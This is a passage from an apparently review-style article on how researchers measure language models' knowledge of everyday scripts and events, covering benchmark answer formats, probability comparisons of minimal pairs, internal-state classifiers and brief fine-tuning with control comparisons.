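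These models are now old, and newer work suggests that the problem is smaller but remains. In *To Skip, to Swap or to Not Swap?*, Yang, Roth and colleagues (2026) asked seven families of models whether steps in instructions were sequential, interchangeable or optional. Larger models trained on more data did better, but all the models gave inconsistent answers about whether a pair of steps was sequential or interchangeable, though a pair can't be both.

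Questions like these test whether a model represents which parts of the usual order are necessary. Writing a script doesn't require this, since a model can write a good cake recipe by putting the steps in a familiar order. A model with a low score may therefore still know the usual sequence. The score is better evidence about whether the model could adapt the recipe, for example if the cook has already made the icing.

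### Models that write better than they choose

Small models produced the strangest results in StepBench. Llama 3.1 8B chose the correct last step for only 21.6% of procedures, below the 25% expected from guessing. Yet the judge found no critical failure in 53.6% of the plans the model wrote from the goal alone. Qwen3 14B found the missing step only 24.9% of the time but wrote valid plans for 66.2% of the goals. It is hard to see how a model could write so many workable plans without knowing how procedures end or what is missing from them.

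A lenient judge isn't enough to explain this. The judge passed about 20% of the plans that human annotators had failed and rejected about 15% of those they had passed. If these rates applied to Llama, about 52% of its plans would really have been valid, almost the same as its score.

Llama's score on the last step is also too low to be bad luck, because random guesses on nearly 7,000 questions would very rarely score more than a point or two from 25%. If Llama had guessed among the options every time and about 14% of its replies had been unusable, it would have scored 21.6%.

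One possible reason is the prompt, which lists the steps of the procedure and then the options, and asks for the answer as a "step_index". A person familiar with such tests would probably take this to mean the number of the chosen option. But after reading a list of five steps, a model could reasonably reply "6", because the missing step is the sixth. If the option numbers run from 1 to 4, that reply is wrong whatever the model knows. The prompt for the missing step has the same wording. Stronger models may be better at working out what "step_index" means.

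Another possibility is that Llama's answers were unreadable. The prompts require replies in JSON, a standard format for structured data, and Rahmani and colleagues count any reply that their software can't read as a failure. If a reply isn't valid JSON, the software removes code formatting, tries looser rules and finally searches the text for the expected fields.

The appendices report unreadable replies for only one model and one task. When Gemini 3 Flash always picked the most likely next token, 440 of its answers to the ordering task were unreadable, about 6% of the total. With random sampling, only 57 were. If those 440 had scored as well as the rest, its score would have been about 63% instead of 58.7%, level with GPT-5.6 Sol. Formatting can affect even a strong model's position in the table. The appendices give no such counts for Llama 3.1 8B or Qwen3 4B, so there is no confirmation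 there that unreadable replies explain their results. Rahmani and colleagues have released the models' outputs, so someone could check.

Other research makes the explanation plausible for Llama. In *When Correct Isn't Usable*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) gave the same model school mathematics problems. It solved 76.9% of them with no instructions about format, but when a simple prompt asked for JSON, only 44.4% of its replies were both correct and valid. A prompt that another model had repeatedly revised raised this to 84.2%. The effect on StepBench is probably smaller, because its software can read some of the replies that Galeone and colleagues rejected, such as valid JSON inside code formatting.

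Qwen3 4B has the opposite problem, because its score for writing plans looks too low. Only 11.2% of its plans were valid, against 57.3% for Qwen3 4B Instruct, a later version of the same size. The two models are close on most of the tasks that supply steps. Qwen3 4B identified the incorrect step 49.7% of the time and the later version 49.9%, and Qwen3 4B was slightly better at restoring the order. It also wrote a valid next step 64.1% of the time, against 68.2% for the later version. A model that can usually write a valid next step should be able to write a valid complete plan more than 11.2% of the time.

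The score is also too low for ordinary bad plans, since the judge would pass about 20% of those. Many of Qwen3 4B's outputs must have been obviously bad, or unreadable and so never judged on their content. A whole plan is the longest answer in the test, so it gives a small model the most opportunity to get stuck repeating itself. *Evaluating Structured Output Robustness of Small Language Models for Open Attribute-Value Extraction* (2025) found that when software couldn't find any structured answer in a model's output, endless repetition was the cause in most cases. These outputs made up about a fifth of the failures from models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, but only 2.4% of those from models with 14 billion.

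Reasoning before answering can also affect one kind of score more than the other. With reasoning, Qwen3 32B's score for finding missing steps rose by 13.2 points, but its score for writing plans rose by only 1.9. This fits the idea that choosing a step takes more than knowing the procedure. Command A Reasoning, however, wrote better plans than Command A but scored 15.2 points lower on finding missing steps. The two models were trained differently, so reasoning may not be the cause.

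Even so, the supplied-step tasks rank models well. Across the 14 sets of results, the rank correlation with plan validity was 0.85 for finding a missing step and 0.96 for restoring the order. The tasks are less reliable as measures of how much any one model knows.

### Which models each format undercounts

More commonly, studies find that models recognise correct answers better than they produce them. *The Future of Facts* (2026) compares this to the difference between remembering a name and picking it from a list, which psychologists have long studied in people. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, found the same pattern with number puzzles and trick questions, and the difference was larger for smaller models.

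This result seems to conflict with StepBench's because the two studies tested choosing in different ways. Hu and Frank compared the probabilities that a model assigned to the possible answers, so the model never had to reply. In StepBench, Llama 3.1 8B had to read a list of options, work out what "step_index" meant and put a number into JSON. In both studies, the smaller models had more trouble with the more demanding format. Hu and Frank also note that wrong options designed to be tempting can make choosing an answer harder than writing one.

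Letting a model choose from supplied answers can also inflate its score. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), accuracy was higher on multiple-choice questions than on written answers, by 11.0 points for Gemini 3 Pro and 21.3 points for GPT-4o mini. Guessing probably accounts for part of the difference between the two models, since a weaker model has more questions to guess on.

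It is hard to predict whether strong current models will do better when they are given options or when they write their own answers. *ClinEdge* (2026) gave seven models six medical cases, each as a multiple-choice question and as a request for a written answer. In 16 of the 42 comparisons, the model passed in one format and failed in the other. Ten of these passes were on the written answer and six were on the multiple-choice question. Six of the ten came from a single case about the neck, so the study is better evidence that format matters than that writing is easier.

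Asking models to write out a script underestimates what models such as BART and T5 know, since they had not learned to write lists. It may also underestimate some small chatbots that can write one step at a time but not a whole plan. Questions that require a label in a set format seem to underestimate small chatbots that write reasonably well, such as Llama 3.1 8B. Exact-order scoring can lower any model's score, but it matters most for the strongest models. They make the fewest real mistakes, so valid alternative orders probably account for a larger share of the marks they lose. Yes-or-no questions about order mainly underestimate models that tend to answer yes, because that tendency makes them appear not to know which steps are independent.

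Researchers could separate these effects by asking a small model for the same step in several ways. They could have it write the last step of a procedure, copy out the correct option, or give that option's number. If Llama 3.1 8B could copy the correct step but not give its number, the answer format would explain the 21.6%.

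## Measuring probabilities and internal states

Researchers can also test what a model has learned without asking it a question. A model computes probabilities for any text it receives, so a researcher can give it a sensible version and a wrong version of a text and check which gets the higher probability. The model doesn't have to follow an instruction, write a list or choose a numbered option, which some small chatbots do badly even when they write reasonable plans. Most studies of this kind test single events, such as a teacher buying a laptop, but at least one tests whole scripts.

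### Scoring a text by its probability

Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in a text quickly gives a tiny number, so researchers add their logarithms instead:

log P(text) = log P(w₁) + log P(w₂ | w₁) + … + log P(w_n | w₁, …, w_{n−1})

Here w₁ to w_n are the tokens. The total is negative, and a total closer to zero means a more probable text. Every extra token can only lower the total, so long texts tend to score worse than short ones. One correction is to average over the tokens and convert the result back into a probability:

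P_norm(text) = exp((1/n) × log P(text))

A minimal pair is two texts that differ in only one respect, such as the order of the same words. This controls for length and word frequency, so the researcher only has to check which text has the higher total probability.

Suppose a researcher gives a model "Mix the batter, then bake it" and "Bake the batter, then mix it". The table shows invented log-probabilities for each word, leaving out the comma.

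| | First verb | the | batter | then | Second verb | it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mix, then bake | −6.0 | −0.5 | −1.5 | −2.0 | −1.5 | −0.5 | −12.0 |
| Bake, then mix | −5.5 | −0.8 | −3.2 | −2.0 | −4.0 | −0.5 | −16.0 |

The difference of 4 in log probability makes the right order e⁴, or about 55, times as probable as the wrong one. Most of the difference comes from "mix", which is unexpected after the batter has been baked. Some comes from "batter", perhaps because people write "bake the cake" more often than "bake the batter", and that part has nothing to do with order.

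The researcher then asks the same model which comes first, with baking as option 1 and mixing as option 2. The model gives "1" a probability of 60% and "2" 40%, so it answers incorrectly. When the researcher swaps the options, the model gives "1" 75% and answers correctly. These numbers are also invented, but they show how a general preference for "1" can hide a weaker preference for the right answer.

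### Impossible and unlikely events

*Event knowledge in large language models* used 1,215 minimal pairs to test five models released between 2018 and 2023. An event in this study is a single action and its participants. Some pairs contrast a possible event with an impossible one, as in "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher". Others contrast a likely event with an unlikely one, as in "The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny".

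A model got a pair right if it gave the sensible version the higher probability. For comparison, people rated how plausible each sentence was, and got a pair right if their average rating was higher for the sensible version. The table shows the share of pairs in the main set that each got right, where guessing would score 0.50.

| | Possible or impossible | Likely or unlikely |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1.00 | 0.95 |
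| MPT | 0.97 | 0.84 |
| RoBERTa | 0.98 | 0.78 |
| BERT | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| GPT-J | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| GPT-2 | 0.95 | 0.74 |

This GPT-2 is the largest version, about twice the size of the one that failed to write a usable cake script. It was right about nearly all the impossible events, but some of that success may reflect knowledge of verbs more than of the world. For example, "bought" needs a subject that can act, which rules out a laptop. A nanny and a boy can both tutor someone, so judging that pair correctly requires knowledge of who usually tutors whom. On pairs of this kind, GPT-2 scored only about halfway between chance and the human score.

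Reporting bias could explain part of this gap, because people often write about unlikely events but almost never about impossible ones. Three of the five models gave a higher probability to a child scolding a principal than to a principal scolding a child.

In all these pairs, the sensible sentence also described a typical event. Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025), in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, tested whether models could still recognise a possible event when it was strange. One of their sentences begins "The cure for the disease was discovered by the" and has several endings:

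- "doctor", which is typical
- "guest", which is odd but possible
- "medication", which is impossible but related to the subject
- "stamp", which is impossible and unrelated

The researchers tested 35 base models from families including Llama 3 and Gemma 2. The models usually preferred the doctor to the medication or the stamp. But in comparisons like the one between the guest and the medication, every model scored at or below chance. The pattern was the same in Mandarin. Larger models didn't do better. In a family of ten models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, scores on these comparisons never rose above chance, and the larger models got slightly worse as training went on.

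Michaelov and colleagues suggest that models may rely on how typical an event is and how closely its words are related, rather than on knowledge of the world. This is a serious objection to treating probability as a measure of what is possible. It is weaker evidence that the models lack that knowledge, because they are trained to predict words. Texts about cures mention medication far more often than guests, so a model could give "medication" the higher probability even if it had learned that medication can't discover anything.

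The problem probably matters more for testing which events belong to a script than for testing their order. In a baking script, an absurd step full of baking words might get a higher probability than a harmless one about answering the phone. When a test changes only the order of the events, both versions contain the same words, so neither has this advantage.

### Asking as an extra task

In *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility*, Kauf, Lenci and colleagues (2024) compared models' probabilities with their answers to direct questions about the same kind of sentence. They tested base and instruction-tuned versions of three 7-billion-parameter models. The table shows the scores of one of them, Mistral, on the likely and unlikely events. Guessing would score 0.25 in the last row and 0.50 in the others.

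| Method | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the probabilities of the two sentences | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| Ask which sentence is more plausible, 1 or 2 | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| Define plausibility, then ask for yes or no | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Ask for a rating from 1 to 7 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Ask for yes or no without a definition | 0.14 | 0.46 |

The base model's probabilities favoured the right sentence 82% of the time, but a researcher who had only asked it yes-or-no questions would have concluded that it contained no information about who tutors whom. The other two models, Falcon and MPT, did no better than chance with any of the prompts, although their probabilities favoured the right sentence in 71% to 79% of these pairs.

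However, comparing probabilities doesn't always give higher scores. The instruction-tuned Mistral did better when it chose between two sentences than when the researchers compared their probabilities. Its score of 0.84 is close to the base model's 0.82, so instruction tuning may have changed how the model's knowledge can be measured more than how much the model knows.

Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, explain that questions about a sentence can give such poor results because they add a task to the one the researcher wants to measure. The model has to interpret the question, judge the sentence and turn its judgement into one of the permitted answers, and it can fail at any of these steps. They found that models' answers to questions about language were generally worse than the judgements implied by their probabilities,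 and became less consistent with those probabilities as the questions moved further from predicting the next word. A wrong answer therefore doesn't prove that the model lacks the knowledge.

Hu and Frank found that the extra task of answering questions is harder for small models, so testing models with questions will exaggerate how much less small models know than large ones. The gap between the two measures should therefore shrink as models get larger.

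In *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability*, Chen and Jumelet (2026) found that comparing probabilities and asking questions gave closer results in a larger model from Google's Gemma 3 family than in a smaller one. They tested grammatical agreement in 101 languages with pairs such as "many details remain" and "many details remains". They compared the probabilities of the two versions, then asked the model which was correct. In the seven languages with the most web text, accuracy was 0.473 higher by probability than by question for the base model with 1 billion parameters, but only 0.070 higher for the one with 27 billion. The smaller model's gap was close to the 0.5 expected from a model that was perfect by one measure and guessed on the other. For the instruction-tuned versions, the gap fell from 0.228 to 0.038.

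Across all the languages, the largest instruction-tuned model in the newer Gemma 4 generation was right 82.3% of the time when asked questions and 76.1% when scored by comparing probabilities. Its base version scored 84.4% on questions and 85.6% by probability. The order reversed mainly because instruction tuning lowered the probability score by more than nine points and the question score by only two. Comparing probabilities can therefore underestimate an instruction-tuned model.

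Pasternak (2026), in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, found another case where asking works better, at least for some models. The test concerned stress, which writers can show with capitals or bold type. If Mary gave her teacher a book and nothing else, but also gave a friend a book, "Mary only gave her teacher a BOOK" is true and "Mary only gave her TEACHER a book" is false. Pasternak tested 17 instruction-tuned models on 282 such pairs. All of them beat chance when measured by probability. Small models did better on this measure than when asked to choose between the two sentences, but some of the larger Gemma 4 models did much better when asked.

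Pasternak argues that models rarely write stressed words unless asked, so both sentences have low probabilities for reasons unrelated to their meaning. When the model only has to choose, the researcher has already supplied the unusual formatting. To test this, Pasternak replaced the capitals and bold type with random strings of symbols. Both kinds of score fell, but the probability-based scores fell proportionally more.

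Pasternak also controlled for the preference for one option seen in the invented cake example. Each pair appears twice, once with the options in each order, and the model passes if the two right answers have a higher combined log-probability than the two wrong ones. In the cake example, the right answers have probabilities of 40% and 75%, which multiply to 0.30, and the wrong ones have 60% and 25%, which multiply to 0.15, so the model passes.

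Pasternak argues that neither measure has to be the true one. Probabilities may test something like producing language, while questions may test something like understanding it, and a model could be better at either. Both October papers cover grammar and meaning, not scripts, so the gap between the two measures could be much larger or smaller for scripts.

### Borderline events in newer models

Kauf and colleagues note that companies increasingly restrict access to the probabilities of their newest models, so researchers often have to test those models by prompting them. In *STRIVE* (August 2026), Baghel, Chrabaszcz and colleagues had six models invent events of graded plausibility for 60 verbs. In one set for "catch", someone catches a football by hand on the pitch. This is clearly plausible for a goalkeeper, somewhat plausible for a referee, somewhat implausible for a hockey player and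 clearly implausible for a ballerina.

With a basic prompt, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 wrote a set that passed every check for only 16.7% of the verbs. The rate rose to 28.3% when it was prompted to reason in writing first, and to 75.0% when it could also revise its sets after feedback on specific faults. The model didn't change, so its score with the basic prompt substantially understated what it could do.

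Even the initial failures don't all show poor knowledge of events, because a set had to get all four levels right and its four characters had to look different enough to tell apart in a photograph. GPT-5.1 also judged the final sets and might have favoured its own work, though it agreed with human raters about as well as they agreed with each other.

Events near the boundary between plausible and implausible were the hardest to judge. The best model correctly classified only 57% of the somewhat implausible events. People also disagreed most about these events, so some of the errors may reflect the lack of a clear answer. The older models in *Event knowledge in large language models* likewise had more trouble with unlikely events than with impossible ones.

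### When a cause is denied or missing

Readers can also use a script to infer what must have happened earlier. *Do large language models and humans have similar behaviors in causal inference* (Hong, Ryzhova and colleagues, 2023) tests whether models use this knowledge in 21 short stories built from the DeScript scenarios. In the cake story, a woman adds star-shaped sprinkles near the end. In one version she got cake decorations earlier, in another none were available, and in a third the earlier passage doesn't mention them.

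The researchers timed 251 people as they read the stories. People slowed down at the mention of sprinkles if the story had said there were no decorations. If the story hadn't mentioned decorations, they read the passage about as fast as when it had said the character got some. They apparently filled in the missing event from their knowledge of the script.

For the models, the researchers used surprisal, the negative logarithm of a word's probability, as the counterpart of reading time:

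surprisal(w) = −log P(w | story so far)

A higher value means a less expected word. Of more than 20 models, only some of the larger ones, including GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and Vicuna, reliably gave an event a higher value when the story had ruled out its cause. None of the three sizes of GPT-2 showed a significant difference. Removing the sentences between the cause and its effect didn't help GPT-2, so the distance between them probably wasn't the only reason it failed. These results are evidence that GPT-2's script knowledge was incomplete, and they don't depend on text it wrote freely.

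No model matched people when the story left out the cause. In the cake story, GPT-3 gave "added", the first word of the phrase about the sprinkles, a probability of 9% when the woman had got decorations, 2% when the story didn't mention them and 1% when there were none. Its average surprisal over the whole phrase was almost the same when decorations weren't mentioned as when there were none. Across all the stories, none of the seven models that had reliably detected a denied cause gave the event significantly lower surprisal when the story omitted the cause than when it denied it.

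Hong and colleagues conclude that the models failed to use script knowledge. The difference between stated and missing causes is poor evidence for that, because many cakes have no sprinkles. Even someone who knew the script perfectly should expect sprinkles more after reading that the baker got decorations.

The failure to distinguish a missing cause from a denied one is more informative. But the version that rules out decorations still contains the words "cake decorations", which can make sprinkles more probable, and Hong and colleagues suggest this as an explanation. The newest GPT-3.5 model leaned slightly in the same direction as people, and 21 stories are too few to detect a small effect. The researchers couldn't test GPT-4 because OpenAI didn't provide the probabilities they needed.

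### Answers that a model ranks first but never gives

Before choosing its next token, a model computes long lists of numbers called internal states. These may contain information that has little effect on its answers or probabilities. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) looked for factual information of this kind.

They define knowing a fact as ranking correct answers above incorrect ones. For a question q, the degree of knowledge is:

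K(q) = (1/|Ω|) × Σ I[S(q, a) > S(q, ã)]

Ω is the set of all pairs (a, ã), where a is a correct answer and ã is a plausible but incorrect one. S is any method of using the model to score an answer, and I is 1 if the correct answer scores higher and 0 otherwise. If "Paris" and "the city of Paris" are both correct and there are three wrong cities, there are six pairs. A model that ranks five of them correctly has a score of 0.83. The full definition also averages over different wordings of the question, although the experiments used one wording each.

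This definition would suit scripts because it allows several correct answers. If a cake script has five events and only the preheating can move, 4 of the 120 possible orders are valid. That gives 464 pairs (4 × 116), each with one valid and one invalid order. A model with a perfect score would rank every valid order above every invalid one, and a preference for preheating early or late wouldn't lower its score.

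Gekhman and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on about 1,700 questions about people's spouses, the makers of products, musicians' record labels and the authors of books. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question and added the correct answer if the model hadn't produced it. Then they scored the answers in two ways:

- **From outside:** by the probability of the answer, with or without the correction for length, or by the probability that the model would call the answer true.
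- **From inside:** by a simple classifier trained on the model's internal states for other questions to tell right answers from wrong ones.

The classifier found more knowledge than any of the outside measures in all three models. The relative difference averaged 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model hadn't produced that answer once in 1,000 attempts. Sampling more answers would be an impractical way to find out what the model knows about those questions.

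The classifier could not have memorised the tested facts, because it trained on different questions. It might still have learned general signs of a correct answer, so its score may partly reflect its own training. Some of the information was clearly usable, however, because using the classifier to choose among the sampled answers raised accuracy by 12% in relative terms over the model's usual answers.

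A classifier can also learn a narrower distinction than the researcher intended. *Event knowledge in large language models* trained similar classifiers to tell plausible sentences from implausible ones. Those trained on impossible events, such as laptops buying teachers, classified new examples of the same kind almost perfectly but did much worse on events that were only unlikely. They had probably learned to detect whether the subject of a verb could act, which would help little in deciding whether a nanny usually tutors a boy.

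Gekhman and colleagues tested facts with short answers, usually a name. A script has many parts, and a model can write some of them correctly while missing others, so the study's percentages can't be applied to scripts. But the same method could test whether GPT-2 had information about the order of steps in baking a cake that didn't show up in its lists or its probabilities.

### Where probability misleads

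A text's probability also depends on how common its words are. In *Event knowledge in large language models*, models tended to give a sentence and its reversed version similar scores, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.95, but human ratings showed no such pattern. The models' scores often depended more on a sentence's words than on whether it made sense.

Rewording also changed the models' scores more than it changed people's ratings. "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The instructor purchased the computer" describe much the same event. Across such pairs, human ratings correlated at 0.90, but the models' scores correlated at only 0.27 to 0.56. A script in common words could therefore get a higher probability than a better script in rarer ones. Minimal pairs avoid most of this problem, but researchers can't use them to compare two scripts written by different people.

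An error can also be harder to detect from the probability of a long text. Kauf and colleagues used the sentence "The girl had a little beak and a bright yellow tail", which makes sense if she has dressed up as a canary. "Beak" was more probable after a sentence about the costume than after an unrelated one in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on the model. The whole sentence was more probable in only 76% to 84% of cases. Once "beak" had appeared, the models gave the yellow tail a higher probability. Similarly, if a script puts the cake in the oven before anyone has mixed the batter, the later steps may still have normal probabilities, which could outweigh the low probability of the one mistake.

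A model's probabilities also don't always reflect the quality of what it writes. Chang and colleagues tested nine versions of each of five Olmo models, saved at different points in training. They ranked the versions by How2Bench score, which rates the procedures a model writes, and by perplexity on the reference steps. Perplexity is 1/P_norm, so a lower value means better prediction. The table shows the correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means they were identical.

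| Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Olmo 2 1B | 0.967 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.867 |
| Olmo 2 7B | 0.667 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.483 |
| Olmo 2 32B | 0.233 |

Perplexity was almost as good a guide to progress as the procedures themselves for the smallest model, but a poor one for the two largest. With only nine versions, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.7 to be significant at the 5% level, so the lower figures are very uncertain. The later versions of a large model may also be so similar that small random differences change their order.

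Another likely reason is that perplexity measures how well a model predicts one wording, while the How2Bench judge accepts many. When Olmo 3 7B trained repeatedly on the source documents, its perplexity on them fell from 10.4 to 1.4 but the procedures it wrote improved only slightly, which fits this explanation.

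## Brief training as a test of prior knowledge

Researchers sometimes use brief training to test whether a language model already had knowledge that its zero-shot answers didn't show. Suppose a model writes bad scripts, is trained briefly on human-written scripts for some activities, and then writes good ones for other activities. It may have known about those other activities all along, and the training may only have made the knowledge easier to reach. Similarly, someone who has forgotten the French they spoke as a child can often relearn it faster than a beginner can learn it, which is a sign that they still knew some of it.

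But the training may also have taught the model much of what it then wrote. To find out, researchers need a comparison, such as a model with the same training but no earlier knowledge.

### GPT-2 after one pass over DeScript

After GPT-2 produced poor zero-shot results, Sancheti and Rudinger trained it on DeScript. They divided the 40 scenarios into eight groups of five. In each run they held out one group, trained GPT-2 for one pass through the human-written sequences for the other 35 scenarios, and had it write five scripts for each held-out scenario. A run took about 13 minutes. The software updated the model's parameters once for every 16 examples, so 3,500 sequences would allow only about 220 updates.

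The average BLEU score rose from 3.1–6.2, depending on the prompt, to 30.7–32.4. The two researchers rated a sample of the new scripts and judged about 80% of the events relevant and 79% of consecutive pairs correctly ordered. Their average rating for missing events was 2.7, where 2 means insignificant omissions and 3 means notable ones.

In one script for going on a train, the passenger goes to the station, buys a ticket, gets on, sits down, reads a newspaper, gets off and leaves the station. The passenger also gets dressed twice and waits for the train after boarding it. The script is still far better than any cake script GPT-2 wrote before training.

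Some of the content could have come from DeScript, because the random grouping often put related scenarios in different groups. Before GPT-2 wrote about flying in an airplane, for example, it was trained on sequences about checking in at an airport. The script that Sancheti and Rudinger print for flying is mostly about the airline counter, the boarding pass and the ticket, and it doesn't include takeoff.

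Another output almost certainly draws on what GPT-2 learned before this training, during its pretraining on a large body of general text. When asked about surfing the internet, which isn't a DeScript scenario, the trained model wrote about driving to the beach and renting a surfboard. This is a bad script for using the internet, but none of the 40 DeScript scenarios involves surfing.

### The same network without pretraining

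To separate the two sources, Sancheti and Rudinger also trained a version of GPT-2 that started with random parameters and had never processed any text. The table shows average BLEU scores, out of 100, after training on DeScript.

| Prompt, for baking a cake | GPT-2 without pretraining | BART | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "here is a sequence of events that happen while baking a cake:" | 16.8 | 19.6 | 32.4 |
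| "describe baking a cake in small sequences of short sentences:" | 17.6 | 19.2 | 32.3 |
| "baking a cake:" | 14.4 | 18.0 | 31.4 |
| "these are the things that happen when you bake a cake:" | 19.3 | 20.8 | 31.3 |
| "here is an ordered sequence of events that occur when you bake a cake:" | 17.7 | 11.7 | 31.0 |
| the scenario between two invented markers | 17.2 | 15.5 | 30.7 |
| the same, with more markers around each event | 18.6 | 19.7 | 30.7 |

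With the first prompt, GPT-2 scored 5.4 before training and 32.4 after it, a gain of 27.0 points. The network without pretraining reached 16.8, so pretraining raised the score after training by 15.6 points. That difference is about six standard errors, too large to attribute to chance. With the other prompts, the advantage ranged from 12.0 to 17.0 points.

The gain of 27.0 points does not split into 15.6 from what GPT-2 already knew and 11.4 from what it learned from DeScript. The blank network presumably started near zero, not at 5.4, so it got nearly all of its 16.8 points from DeScript. More importantly, the 15.6 points include every advantage of pretraining, and knowing scripts is only one of them.

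Part of GPT-2's advantage was that it could already write English sentences, while the blank network had to learn spelling, vocabulary and grammar from a few thousand short lists. GPT-2 could also make better use of the examples, because it had learned that an underground train is a kind of train and could apply events from one scenario to another. The blank network might have narrowed the gap with more passes over the data. If so, part of the 15.6-point difference reflects GPT-2's faster learning.

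Even the blank network's score of 16.8 doesn't show that it had learned much about unseen activities. Many events, such as going somewhere or getting something, recur across scenarios. Sancheti and Rudinger also put every script into numbered form before scoring it, so the list numbers could count as matches. With a common kind of smoothing, a list of eight three-word events would score about 5 even if it shared only the numbers with the references. A simple check would be to score each script against the human sequences for a different scenario, such as a cake script against the human sequences for bus rides. Any remaining score would come from format and style.

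The result is good evidence that pretraining helped, and the surfboard example shows that it provided some knowledge of activities. To measure that knowledge, researchers would need a network that could already write English but had learned little about everyday life.

### BART's low score and T5's mixed record

Across the seven prompts, the trained BART averaged 17.8, the blank GPT-2 17.4 and the pretrained GPT-2 31.4. The gap between a pretrained model and a blank one probably doesn't measure prior knowledge. By that measure, BART would have had almost none, which is hard to believe because it had learned to restore damaged documents, some of which must have described everyday activities.

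BART's outputs suggest that the training went wrong. One script for going on a train includes sensible events such as finding a seat, but breaks into strings of "Alpha", "Omega" and "Delta". The outputs also have stray special markers between events, unlike GPT-2's. A script for a barbecue reads better and mentions a grill, charcoal and lighter fluid. The lighter fluid could have come from the training sequences about making a bonfire, but the grill and charcoal more likely came from pretraining.

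The comparison is also wrong for BART, because the blank network was a GPT-2. A blank BART might have scored well below 17.8, and the difference would suggest that pretraining had helped BART too.

T5 did even worse and had trouble learning the format of the examples, so Sancheti and Rudinger report no scores for it. They suggest that BART and T5 struggled because one part of each network reads the input and another writes the output. Such a model has to produce a whole script from a short scenario name.

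Earlier work with T5 makes that explanation doubtful. In *proScript*, Sakaguchi and colleagues fine-tuned T5 to write scripts and said this was the first demonstration that pretrained language models could learn to write good ones. They paid people to list five to seven essential events for each scenario, estimate how long each event takes, and draw arrows to show their order. This produced 6,414 scripts for activities from signing into an email account to opening a small business.

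The models had two tasks. In the first, they received the events in no particular order and had to draw the arrows between them. In the second, they received only the scenario and had to write the events and draw the arrows. The table shows how closely the arrows in the first task matched the reference, as an F1 score from 0 to 100.

| Who drew the arrows | Scripts used for training | F1 |
|---|---|---|
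| Random choice | – | 21.0 |
| T5, 11 billion parameters | 100 | 52.3 |
| T5, 11 billion parameters | 1,000 | 60.6 |
| T5, 11 billion parameters | 3,252 | 75.7 |
| T5, large (770 million) | 3,252 | 63.6 |
| People | – | 89.3 |

The large T5 learned this task reasonably well, so T5 models of that size can learn from scripts. However, Sakaguchi and colleagues tried only the biggest T5 on the writing task, so their results don't prove that the large one could have written good scripts with better training. They also tried BART on the ordering task and mention in a footnote that it did badly. BART's low scores after training on DeScript may therefore reflect a more general difficulty with this kind of training.

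After training on 100 scripts, the largest T5 had made more than half of its total improvement over random choice. So few examples can't have taught it the order of events in some 2,000 test scenarios, which suggests that it had learned much of this in pretraining. But F1 rose by another 23 points with more training, and the gain was about as large for scenarios from other sources as for those that resembled the training set. T5 seems to have been getting better at the task in general, perhaps at deciding which events depend on each other. Without a T5 that hadn't been pretrained for comparison, it is hard to separate this improvement from knowledge the model already had.

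For the writing task, Sakaguchi and colleagues also trained T5 on 130,000 wikiHow procedures before training it on the scripts. Human judges slightly preferred the results, but the generated scripts needed more corrections, an average of 5.38 edits instead of 4.97. The researchers think this may be because wikiHow puts steps in a single fixed order, whereas their scripts allow several orders. T5's original pretraining may also have already covered most of what the procedures could add about everyday activities.

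### When the test does the learning

The same problem affects any test that involves training. Hewitt and Liang (2019) raised it in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* about probes, which are classifiers trained on a model's internal states, like the one Gekhman and colleagues used. If a probe can tell nouns from verbs, the states may contain that distinction, or the probe may have learned it from its own training examples.

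They proposed giving the probe a second task that it could only memorise. In this control task, every word gets a random part of speech and keeps it, so "dog" might always count as a preposition. Knowing English grammar is no help with this. They called the difference between the two scores selectivity:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A test on ELMo, a language model from 2018, compared two probes. The one with an extra layer scored 97.3% on real parts of speech and 92.8% on random labels, a selectivity (the difference between the two scores) of only 4.5 points. The simpler probe scored 97.2% and 71.2%, a selectivity of 26.0 points. The two were almost equally accurate on the real task, but the simpler probe's success is better evidence about ELMo because that probe was worse at memorising. For parts of speech, using fewer training examples also improved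 selectivity, because the probe needed fewer examples to learn real grammar than to memorise random labels. This supports keeping the training brief when testing for prior knowledge.

Researchers disagree about how to build such controls. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts the need for them but objects that a control task gives each word one fixed label, while a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probing method that scored 74.5% on the control task, which made it look unselective by this measure, though it looked highly selective by another. The paper questions whether success on random labels must come entirely from the probe. Pretraining may help a model learn almost anything, including nonsense, which would also complicate the comparison between GPT-2 and a blank network.

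Tuning a prompt can also teach answers, even though it leaves the model unchanged. Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, tuned prompts for BERT on one set of Wikidata facts and tested them on a different set, which Petroni and colleagues had used. The tuned prompts reached 48.6% accuracy, compared with 31.1% for handwritten templates. But prompts tuned for a copy of BERT with random parameters, which had no prior knowledge, also produced some correct answers.

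Those answers could be learned from the training facts. Antarctica was the answer for 72% of the facts about which continent a place is on. A simple word-counting program that used only the training facts got 24.6% of the test facts right, partly by learning that BMW makes cars with "BMW" in their names. One automatically generated prompt for the position a person held made the real BERT answer "bishop" every time.

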